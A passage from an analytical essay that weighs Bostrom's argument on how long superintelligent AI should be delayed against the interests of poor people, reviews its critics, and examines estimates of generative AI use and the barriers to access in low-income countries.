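| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

The level of risk matters more than any of the refinements. In the table, the best delay is zero at a 5 percent risk and roughly seven to eleven years at 50 percent. Two people who agree entirely about ethics will therefore disagree about a pause if one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 50.

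Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished system, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years just before wide deployment would achieve the most. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop AI faster than the world otherwise would and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This result favours rules that require testing before release over limits on chips or data centres, which slow development earlier, even when governments adopt them for other reasons.

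### Why the poor might want to hurry

The best launch date differs from person to person. A sick 80-year-old would probably die during a ten-year delay that a healthy 20-year-old would probably survive. Someone whose life is hard also has less to lose in a catastrophe, and more to gain from the abundance a successful launch might bring, than someone who is comfortable. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should prefer an earlier launch.

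Prioritarianism, the ethical view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, strengthens this conclusion. A prioritarian planner would give extra weight to the people who, on this reasoning, gain most from speed, and so would choose an earlier date than a planner who weighted everyone equally. This extra weight is separate from the point that $100 is more useful to a poor person than to a rich one. A prioritarian would favour the poor person even if both would get the same use from the money.

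Bostrom argues that poor people can expect to die sooner on average than rich people, and that this adds to the case for developing AI quickly. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries, he notes, can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. People in poor countries are much younger on average, so they may be better able to wait than this figure suggests. Counting the remaining years of everyone now alive narrows the gap considerably, but he maintains that it does not close or reverse it.

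A rough check casts doubt on this reply. Bostrom estimates remaining life for the world as a whole by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. Life expectancy is about 67 in Malawi and 85 in Japan, but the median age is about 18 in Malawi and 49 in Japan. The same subtraction leaves 49 years for Malawi and 36 for Japan. This is a crude comparison of only two countries, and proper life tables might narrow the difference. But if the pattern is common, people in low-income countries have more years to lose in a catastrophe and can wait longer for AI's benefits. The case for hurrying on their behalf would then depend on their poverty and illness rather than their life expectancy.

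The answer also depends on whether people are worse off for having few years left or for having lived few years so far. A prioritarian who takes the first view gives extra weight to the old, which favours speed, while the second view gives extra weight to the young and favours delay. Bostrom uses an example to reject the second view. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

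He thinks comparing the total length of people's lives is more plausible. This favours an earlier launch in rich countries, because children there can expect longer lives than people now in middle age. He concedes that the result is unclear in poor countries, where high infant mortality gives newborns a much shorter expected life than young adults who have survived childhood.

The best delay is significantly longer on another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 adds little, like pouring water into a full cup. Centuries of extra life then lose most of their value. The young also get more weight, because an early launch might kill them before they reach 70.

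Bostrom argues that people find the full cup view attractive because old age now usually brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that a 300th year would matter as much as a 30th. The full cup view gives priority to preventing early deaths, which are common in poor countries. On this view, an AI that found a better malaria treatment would still be very valuable, but a 1,400-year life would not be.

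### A break-even for ordinary benefits

Most versions of the development argument promise something much more modest than 1,400-year lives, such as better diagnosis or a new drug a few years earlier. A simple calculation shows how much delay might be worthwhile in that case. Let p be the amount by which a delay cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, L the number of years a person has left, and b the life-years that the person loses for each year of delay. The delay saves pL life-years on average, so it pays as long as it lasts less than

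pL / b years.

As an illustration, if p is 1 percent, L is 40 years and b is 0.1, or about five weeks of life for each year of waiting, the limit is 4 years. If only 15 percent of the benefit arrives, because of the obstacles that already keep most people in low-income countries from using AI, b falls to 0.015 and the limit rises to about 27 years. The limit rises because poor people lose less from a delay if they would have received less of the benefit, while their loss from extinction stays the same.

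Unequal benefits can also reverse the effect of prioritarianism. Suppose a rich person would receive the whole benefit and a poor person 15 percent of it, and each has 40 years left to live. If their life-years count equally, a delay that cuts the risk by 1 percent is worthwhile if it lasts up to about 7 years. If the poor person's life-years count three times as much, the limit rises to about 11 years. Extra concern for the poor shortens the best delay only if the poor have more to gain from speed than others, relative to what they would lose in a catastrophe.

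A defender of Bostrom could answer, with some force, that he has in mind a far larger benefit, radical life extension. Under his assumptions, a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of at most about five months for someone who is sure to get the treatment. The limit is about six months for someone with a 15 percent chance of getting it, because even that chance adds about 200 expected years of life, and about a year and a half for someone with a 1 percent chance. Unequal access therefore matters a great deal for ordinary benefits, but much less for radical life extension unless the poor have almost no chance of getting it.

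One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got 1,400-year lives. The average person's remaining life would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking under the launch-or-never calculation would fall from 97 percent to about one in 80,000. This case is extreme, since medicines usually spread and become cheaper, but Bostrom's models can't rule it out. He notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but places such differences outside the scope of his paper, even though they are central to the development argument.

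Ordinary medicine also affects how urgent superintelligence is. Bostrom calculates that if ageing were about to slow by 90 percent without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. He is considering breakthroughs against ageing, but many early deaths in low-income countries come from diseases that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Paying for those treatments would save lives sooner and make waiting for safer AI less dangerous for poor people.

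### What his critics say

In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out much of what people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, but thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament. He also pointed out that someone who would delay AI for a child's sake might want to hurry it for a parent's.

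A little concern for future generations changes the results considerably. Another commenter on the forum version rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and those making the sacrifice could still expect to live 1,008 years, compared with 1,120. This is probably the most useful criticism in the discussion, because it keeps Bostrom's assumptions about medicine and risk and shows how much his results depend on ignoring people not yet born.

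A harsher critic thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already do far more for their living citizens than for people who might exist in the far future, and that philosophers routinely work out the implications of one position at a time. The critic accepted that governments favour the living but said this was drastically different from being indifferent to extinction.

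In a footnote, Bostrom allows "risk" to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the launch-or-never model then treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as a plan to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model does not account for distribution, that deliberately killing some people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that egalitarians would object to such unequal results. His reply is reasonable, but it means that the simple model cannot support claims about the poor, since those claims are entirely about distribution.

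Some commenters disagreed about whether a delay harms anyone. One argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who then die, just as someone who stopped a surgeon at gunpoint would harm the person on the operating table. Another replied that the disease killed them, and that nobody has a right to discoveries scientists have not made. People who say that a safety rule "hurts the poor" are taking a side in this dispute. They could accept the balance premise without taking a side, because the deaths count against delay on either view.

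Others worried about outcomes worse than death. Powerful people might get AI to obey them alone and use it to dominate everyone else permanently, and poor countries could do little to resist. Bostrom's models leave out this possibility, since in them a launch either kills everyone or improves life for those still alive.

### Häggström and the question of consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks both Bostrom's paper and the decision to publish it. He acknowledges Bostrom as a major influence but finds the paper's apparent support for acceleration "abhorrent." He complains that the person-affecting standpoint gives Bostrom deniability, since Bostrom can say he was only exploring what one view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone.

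Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He suspects an average person would find it absurd to be offered a 1,000-year life in return for even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He gives no survey evidence for this, and very sick people might answer differently. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This objection does not depend on his guess about what people would choose.

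Kulveit had raised a similar point on the forum, where Bostrom replied that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. He thought the same analysis could help whoever ends up deciding about AI, and he expected the real process to fall short of full legitimacy. His reply explains why the calculations could be useful, but not whether companies in a few rich countries may take the risk for everyone else. A philosopher's estimate of what a poor person should prefer is not that person's consent. Most people live in developing countries, so a worldwide majority would have to include many of them.

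Bostrom writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, pushing research into secret or military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban. Poorly designed rules might also slow useful applications without reducing the dangers. These are good reasons to examine a proposed rule carefully, but he has not shown that any existing rule has these effects. Someone who cites the paper against a modest testing requirement would also have to explain why the requirement is not the kind of short, late pause that Bostrom favours.

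### Safety before speed in 2003

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from an impersonal standpoint. He estimated that each second of delay in colonising our part of the universe loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a slight increase in the chance that humanity ever settles them outweighs any delay people are likely to cause. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, compared with about five months on the 2026 paper's assumptions about living people.

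Bostrom's 2003 paper already said that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first, so he has not contradicted himself. He also considered the case where nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the distant future. Each living person would then lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a loss he put "in the same big ballpark as other ongoing human tragedies" such as poverty, hunger and disease. On those assumptions, reducing existential risk is very important but does not automatically come before helping the poor now.

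The 2026 standpoint also leaves out many of the people the development argument is supposed to help. Low-income countries are growing quickly, and a large share of the people who will live there in 2060 have not been born. Faster progress might give them better medicine as they grow up, but a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living. Campaigners against poverty normally care about the next generation of children, and counting those children makes the case for a safer and slower launch considerably stronger.

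## How many people in low-income countries use AI

Microsoft estimates that between 6 and 11 percent of working-age adults in most low-income countries used a generative AI product in early 2026. World Bank researchers, using web traffic data, estimate a far lower share. The difference matters for the reach premise because a safety rule can't take AI away from people who don't have it. Neither method works well in the poorest countries, which have the least data.

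### How Microsoft makes its estimate

Microsoft calls its measure AI diffusion, meaning the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It publishes figures for 147 economies. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the calculation, which in outline is

AI diffusion = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (mobile scaling factor).

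The share of Microsoft users who use AI comes from telemetry, the anonymised diagnostic data that Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. The data show visits to any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The researchers exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this minimum covers all the activity Microsoft observes, not just AI use, so anyone who meets it counts as an AI user after one visit to ChatGPT. Where unusually few people share their data, the researchers blend the local result with the global average. In a country with half the normal rate of sharing, each makes up half of the estimate.

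The researchers next adjust for people without a computer. They estimate how many PCs and tablets each country has per working-age person and convert the result to a scale that starts at 0.1, so the country with the fewest devices counts as if a tenth of its adults had one. They added this floor because they thought the results for countries with few devices would otherwise be unrealistically low.

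The floor greatly raises the scores of countries with few devices. Suppose the worst-equipped country has 1 device per 100 adults and the country at the 90th percentile, which the formula gives a score of 1, has 81. A country with 5 devices per 100 adults then scores 0.145, almost three times its real ratio of devices to adults. Some upward correction may be right, since several people often share a computer in poor countries. But the size of this correction is arbitrary, and it most affects the countries about which Microsoft has the least information.

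The mobile scaling factor adds people who use AI on phones. Misra and colleagues take each country's ratio of phone to desktop web traffic from the analytics company StatCounter and assume that AI use has the same ratio. If 3 percent of adults use AI on a computer and phone traffic is three times desktop traffic, the model adds 9 percentage points for phones, then subtracts 0.27 points for people counted twice, which gives 11.7 percent. Most of that estimate depends on assumptions that the researchers describe as "difficult to validate." A person in rural Mozambique with only a cheap phone is probably less likely to use a chatbot than an office worker in Maputo with a laptop, so the estimate is probably too high.

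Microsoft's regular reports say the company also adjusts for internet access, but the published formula has no term for it. Misra and colleagues use internet access only to calculate a separate figure, the share of internet users who use AI.

The measure also leaves out people who benefit from AI without using a chatbot, such as farmers who get AI-generated forecasts by text message and patients whose nurses consult ChatGPT.

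### Countries that share an estimate

Microsoft has too little data to make separate estimates for 36 of the 147 economies it covers, 29 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. It groups these countries with their neighbours and gives every member the group's average. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), eight East African countries, including Burundi, Ethiopia and Uganda, have the same diffusion rate of 7.6 percent. Twelve West African countries, including Mali and Nigeria, all have a rate of 10.1 percent. Of the sub-Saharan countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 2025, only Gambia and Rwanda have their own estimates, at 11.4 and 7.2 percent.

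Some of the results are hard to believe. Malawi shares its figure of 10.9 percent with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. That is higher than the figure for Kenya, which has its own estimate of 8.7 percent and more than three times Malawi's income per person. Mali and Niger also rank above Ukraine.

According to Misra and colleagues' full table, 66 percent of Ugandan internet users used AI in the first half of 2025, a higher share than in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, the two world leaders. That figure comes from dividing an average for all of East Africa by Uganda's very low rate of internet access, so it is almost useless as an estimate of AI use in Uganda.

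Misra and colleagues avoid this problem in their main analysis of internet users by leaving out the grouped countries. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates, 23 percent of internet users used AI on average, compared with 20 percent in the other countries. In Zambia, which is just above the low-income band, 12 percent of all working-age adults used AI, but 34 percent of those online did. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is getting online, not a lack of interest.

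That may well be true, but the first people to get internet access in a poor country are usually richer and better educated than those who follow. The researchers accept that later users may take up AI more slowly. They also cite Google searches as support, listing Sri Lanka among the countries with exceptionally high interest in ChatGPT. Yet they estimate that only 6 percent of adults and 12 percent of internet users in Sri Lanka use AI, so high search interest evidently doesn't always mean high use.

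### Whether the gap is widening

Microsoft says the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is widening. The latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, appear in a Thai news report, RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The series follows, with the ratio of the two rates added.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
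|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown in every period, but the ratio has hardly moved, and a person in the North is still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as a person in the South. In the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew slightly faster proportionally in the South, by about 5.2 percent against 4.7 percent in the North. When use grows at the same proportional rate in two groups, the gap in points widens until the leading group starts to run out of new users. If the South kept adding 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach the North's early-2025 level in the second half of 2028.

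We can learn little about the poorest countries from these averages. The world figure implies that the Global North has only about a fifth of the people Microsoft counts, so its "South" must include China as well as India. Those two countries have nearly half of the South's working-age population, and their diffusion rates in early 2026 were 16.4 percent in China and 17.6 percent in India. The shared estimate for the eight East African countries was 7.6 percent, up 1.2 points from the first half of 2025, while the United States gained 5 points.

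### Low-income and middle-income countries

World Bank researchers Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, used web-traffic data from the analytics company Semrush to track the 60 most-visited AI tools up to the middle of 2025. They found that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries did. Middle-income countries fell in between, at 5.8 percent for the upper band and 4.7 percent for the lower one, which includes India.

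An internet user in a lower-middle-income country was nearly seven times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. The gap between high-income and lower-middle-income countries was only about fivefold. India is a lower-middle-income country, so a speaker who cites Indian figures to show what AI is doing for the global poor leaves out the larger gap.

In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report that ChatGPT received almost 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones in May 2025. The share of people using it was about 34 times as high, so most of the gap comes from how few people in poor countries use ChatGPT at all. Those who do use it seem to visit somewhat less often.

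Anthropic's data show a similar pattern. The company's Economic Index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Mahler and colleagues report that scores in poorer countries are about a tenth of those in high-income ones. But Claude is popular with programmers, so a country's score may depend heavily on the size of its software industry.

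Income does not fully determine how many people use AI. Microsoft puts AI use at 29.7 percent in Jordan, a middle-income country, close to the United States at 31.3 percent, but at only 7.8 percent in Bangladesh. Middle-income countries supplied more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to eTrade for all's *Strengthening AI Foundations*, a summary of a World Bank report.

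The World Bank and Microsoft figures for low-income countries differ widely. Only about 27 percent of people there were online in 2024. If 0.7 percent of those online used ChatGPT, that is about two in every thousand of the population, or perhaps four in every thousand working-age adults. Microsoft's estimates for the same period, mostly between 6 and 9 percent, are around twenty times higher.

The estimates differ partly because Microsoft counts 19 services and the World Bank figure covers only ChatGPT. Web-traffic data also probably miss many people who use the ChatGPT app on a phone. But there is good reason to doubt the Microsoft figures too. Mahler and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5 percent of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023. That would be at most about 9 percent of working-age adults. Unless digital skills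 have spread quickly since then, Microsoft's estimates can be right only if most people who can send an email also use AI. The true share is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

The sources also differ about growth. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Liu and colleagues found that national income per person strongly predicts growth in adoption. Both could be right, because a country that goes from one user per thousand people to three has tripled its use while adding very few users. Fast growth from a low base would still matter for a rule that lasts ten years.

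### Who the users are and what they do

Data on individual users in low-income countries are scarce, so most of what researchers know comes from global samples or middle-income countries. The World Bank's first study of AI web traffic, which ran to March 2024, found that users were disproportionately young, highly educated and male. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and several universities, used first names to guess users' sex. About four fifths of early ChatGPT users had typically masculine names, but by mid-2025 slightly more than half of users had typically feminine ones. This result is worldwide and may not hold in countries where women are less likely than men to own a phone.

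Mahler and colleagues report that in middle-income countries, information-technology workers and teachers account for nearly three quarters of all AI use. Farmers, nurses, shopkeepers and everyone else account for the rest. In high-income countries, use is spread much more widely across jobs.

The best available evidence on how AI use differs between cities and the countryside is about exposure, which means how much of a person's job AI could do or assist with. Exposure is heavily concentrated in cities, and its strongest predictor is education beyond secondary school. Women are generally more exposed than men because more of them work in clerical, professional and service jobs. High exposure doesn't always mean high use. Managers, for example, are highly exposed but use AI relatively little. Still, probably few of the current users in Niger or Malawi are farmers.

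People also use AI for different things than the examples in political speeches suggest. In the OpenAI study, practical advice, looking up information and writing made up nearly four fifths of conversations, and more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Anthropic found in September 2025 that programming accounted for over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. In its January 2026 report, the company said that people in poorer countries were more likely to use Claude for coursework.

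These uses could be very valuable. A student in Lilongwe whose school has no physics teacher may gain more from a chatbot than a student in London. But this kind of usage data can't show whether students learned anything, and it offers little evidence that AI is already filling in for missing doctors.

### Free services and frontier models

None of the usage figures shows how many people in low-income countries use a frontier model. Prices suggest that very few pay for one. A standard ChatGPT or Claude subscription has long cost about $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is 0.3 percent of annual income per person in the United States, around 40 percent in Malawi and more than 100 percent in Burundi. Even at a quarter of the price, a subscription would cost about a tenth of the average Malawian income. Almost all users in these countries must therefore depend on free services, or on access that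 an employer or aid project pays for.

Free users can sometimes use the newest models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free ChatGPT users could send it a limited number of messages before the service switched them to a smaller version. Companies also add better models to their free services over time, and the improvement can be large. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* gives scores on a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-3.5, once the best model available to free ChatGPT users, scored 16, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Use in South Korea rose sharply as the newer models arrived, although new government policies and a craze for AI-generated pictures also helped.

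This bears on the dependence premise. If a government blocks a new model that only subscribers can use, a user in Malawi on a free service loses little, but in a long slowdown that user would miss later improvements to the free service. That loss would be greatest for people whose languages AI still handles badly, if newer models would have handled them better.

### DeepSeek in Africa

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and open-weight models. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at about 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe.

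Those shares are large for a company that most people had not heard of before January 2025, but the market is small. If 6.8 percent of working-age Ethiopians used AI and 18 percent of those users chose DeepSeek, about 1.2 percent of working-age Ethiopians used DeepSeek. The 6.8 and 18 percent figures are both uncertain, because Microsoft has too little data on Ethiopia to calculate a separate diffusion rate for it.

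Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity partly to price. The chatbot has no paid version, so users don't need a credit card, which few people in low-income countries have. DeepSeek and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei also promoted it in African markets through partnerships and links with telecom services. Restrictions on American services help explain DeepSeek's popularity in Russia, Iran and Cuba, but they matter less in most African countries.

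Microsoft sells a competing chatbot and has an interest in warning American officials about Chinese rivals, which is a reason for some caution about its account. But other evidence suggests that DeepSeek is unusual. Liu and colleagues found that AI tools from outside the United States get most of their traffic from their home markets, and several Chinese tools get more than 90 percent of theirs from China. DeepSeek seems to have become an exception in parts of Africa because it is good, free and promoted locally.

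DeepSeek also offers its flagship model free to anyone through its chatbot, and Microsoft describes the model as able to compete with top American systems. This complicates the assumption that poor users get only second-rate AI. Microsoft's figures count visits to the chatbot but not applications that local developers build on the downloaded weights, as was done with Qwen and Gemma for the Ugandan models. DeepSeek's influence in Africa could therefore be greater than its share of users.

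### The billion users of American platforms

Kratsios has said that American AI platforms have a billion users and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. The second claim would be true even if no one in a low-income country used AI, so it is not evidence that the technology already serves the developing world. For a quarter of the billion users to be American, nearly every adult in the United States would have to use these platforms. Microsoft's estimate of AI use among working-age Americans implies only about 70 million users, which would put more than 90 percent of the billion abroad.

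Many of those foreign users live in rich places such as Europe and Japan, and many others live in middle-income countries such as India and Brazil. Low-income countries have more than 600 million people but account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use. If the billion users are spread the same way, fewer than 10 million of them live in low-income countries, which is at most about 3 percent of working-age adults there.

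## What keeps people in poor countries from using AI

Most people in low-income countries would still be unable to use a chatbot if governments repealed every AI safety rule. About three quarters of them are offline, and more than half have no electricity. The cause premise is true only if a safety rule, rather than an obstacle like these, reduces or delays people's access. The table compares low-income and high-income countries, using World Bank figures and data-centre shares from Mahler and colleagues.

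| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity (2023) | under half | nearly everyone |
| People who use the internet (2024) | about a quarter | 93% |
| Adults who own any mobile phone (2024) | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone | about 60% of a month's income | about 4% |
| Price of a basic fixed internet connection | 29% of a month's income | about 1% |
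| Share of the world's data-centre capacity (2025) | under 0.1% | 77% |

### Electricity, internet and phones

A phone uses little power, and people without electricity at home can often charge one at a shop or from a small solar panel. A clinic or school that wants to run computers all day needs more power, and even a grid connection may not supply it reliably, since about three quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts.

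In sub-Saharan Africa, 81 percent of people live within range of mobile broadband but only 30 percent use the internet, according to ICTworks, a website about technology in aid work. About half the population therefore has a signal but doesn't use the internet, while about a fifth has no signal. Satellite services such as Starlink, which Rwanda and Nigeria have let into their markets, could reach that fifth. They would do much less for people who have a signal but can't afford a phone or data.

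Mobile data is expensive in low-income countries, but a text conversation with a chatbot uses very little of it. Mahler and colleagues put the price of 5 gigabytes at more than 15 percent of the average person's total budget in these countries, where food takes about 60 percent. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* reports that an answer from an AI assistant on WhatsApp in Sierra Leone used less than one kilobyte, compared with about 2.5 megabytes for an ordinary web search. At that rate, the answers to 50 questions a day for a month would use about 1.5 megabytes, less than a single search. The price of data is a weaker obstacle to text-based AI than the 5-gigabyte figure implies, although photographs, voice messages and downloading an app all use far more data.

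Getting a phone may be a bigger problem. More than a third of adults in low-income countries don't own even a basic one, and a smartphone costs over half a month's income. Across low- and middle-income countries, women are 13 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone. Governments can lower the price by cutting taxes. The World Bank credits Kenya's removal of a 16 percent tax on handsets with more than tripling purchases. But phone ownership was growing quickly across Africa at the time, so the tax cut was probably not the only cause.

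Some AI services work by voice call or text message on basic phones, so users don't need to buy a smartphone. But someone has to build each service and pay to run it, and it doesn't help a farmer whose crop or language it doesn't cover.

### Skills, language and local data

Nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't read and understand a simple text. A voice assistant can read its answers aloud, but users still need to know enough to spot a bad one. A farmer has to judge whether planting advice suits a particular field, and a nurse has to notice when a suggested dose is wrong. Digital skills are scarcer than literacy. In 2023, fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries used basic services such as email.

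Language is another barrier. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where nearly half of all addresses lead to pages in English. For most African languages, developers have fewer than 10 hours of recorded speech that is clearly legal to use, far too little to build a voice assistant that can handle different accents and background noise. Countries whose main languages have little digital text seem to have about a fifth fewer AI users than others, after accounting for income, electricity, internet access and age. That estimate relies on Microsoft's usage data, which are weakest in the poorest countries.

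A project in Malawi suggests that some of this is cheap to fix. The World Bank and Malawi's research network signed 15 agreements with broadcasters, publishers and government agencies to use their material. The supply of good recordings in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, rose from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of under $10 an hour, or roughly $100,000 in total. Researchers can use the recordings now, but companies must wait for a paid licence that the project is still developing.

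Even a tool that works in the local language may give wrong advice because its developers trained it on data from elsewhere. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool trained in rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A tool that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. A clinic with electricity, internet and a free AI tool may still gain little until somebody collects local data and adapts the tool.

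### Computing power

Low-income countries have almost no data centres. Sub-Saharan Africa as a whole has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, and only 5 percent of its data centres are ready for AI, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The United States has 20,000 times as many servers per person as low-income countries.

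The shortage of data centres in poor countries explains little about why ordinary people there don't use AI, because a chatbot can run on computers in another country. A student in Lilongwe who has internet access can use a server in Ireland. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* counts 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI, so people in most countries already depend on computers abroad. The shortage mainly affects local developers who want to train or adapt models, since they must rent computing power from foreign companies and usually pay in dollars.

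### What AI costs

A standard $20-a-month subscription costs about 40 percent of the average Malawian income, which is roughly $50 a month. For an American earning the average of about $7,000 a month, the same share would be about $2,800. Most Malawians earn less than the average, because a small number of richer people raise it. OpenAI's cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, costs $8 a month in the United States, which would still be 16 percent of the average Malawian income.

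Free services remove this cost for individuals, but a developer who builds an app on a company's model normally pays for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed list, which companies compile mostly from text in English and other widely used languages. A common English word is usually one token. If the list has no entries for a script, the tokenizer splits the text into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and counts each byte as a token.

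The Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins its first article with "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." In English, that is 12 words and a full stop, or about 13 tokens. The Amharic version has 34 letters and a closing mark, each stored as three bytes. A tokenizer with no entries for the Ethiopic script would need at least 105 tokens, one for each byte, or about eight times as many as in English. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for text written by GPT-5 at the model's 2025 launch. At that price, a million sentences of this length would cost $130 in English and, with such a tokenizer, $1,050 in Amharic.

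Eight times is close to a worst case for Amharic, because most tokenizers combine at least some of the bytes. Languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Swahili and Chichewa, usually have a smaller disadvantage. Companies can reduce the difference by choosing a better tokenizer. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, its new tokenizer cut a sample text in Gujarati, an Indian language, from 145 tokens to 33, and the same text in English from 27 to 24. The cost of Gujarati fell from more than five times the English cost to about 1.4 times, without any change in the law.

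### Where companies choose to sell

Companies decide which countries to serve, and small, poor ones are rarely a priority. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it left out several African countries, including Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. It added those two about a year later, though no AI safety law had required the delay.

AI companies have focused much more on India. Besides OpenAI's free year there, the phone company Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of a paid plan from the AI search company Perplexity in 2025. Its rival Jio then offered customers 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan. A company that gives its product away in India can hope to win hundreds of millions of regular users, some of whom may later pay. It has no comparable reason to do this in Burundi. Google did offer university students in several African countries, including Rwanda, a free year of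 its paid plan, but few Rwandans go to university.

Paying foreign providers is a separate obstacle. The World Bank reports that firms in developing countries may be unable to get foreign currency or use a credit card to buy tokens. Larger technology firms often find a way around this, but smaller ones can't. A developer in Malawi could have enough money in kwacha, the local currency, and still be unable to pay for a model.

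Some of the obstacles are rules unrelated to AI safety. In Ethiopia, a new firm must show a lease on a physical office before it can get a tax number, which shuts out software businesses run from home. Firms in Bangladesh, especially large ones, name the cost of complying with regulation among the main obstacles to adopting new hardware or software. A politician who wants poor countries to use more AI could usefully campaign against rules like these.

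### Why access alone is not enough

*Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study by Kapur and Rosenberg for the American think tank New America, used interviews, surveys and case studies to examine people and organisations already trying to use AI in developing countries. Kapur and Rosenberg concluded that adoption depends far more on how well a tool fits local systems than on how capable the model is. For example, a diagnostic assistant might perform very well on a medical exam and still go unused because it doesn't work with the clinic's paper records. They also found that obstacles tend to accumulate for people who already face exclusion, particularly women.

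More hopefully, the study also found that scarcity has led developers to invent cheaper methods, such as running AI on small local devices and collecting data with the help of the people who will use it. Because the study covers the Global South in general and concentrates on AI projects, it probably reveals more about why pilot schemes stall than about people who have never been online. Its main finding, if right, weakens the dependence premise, since a clinic loses less from a rule on the most capable models if capability was never its main problem.

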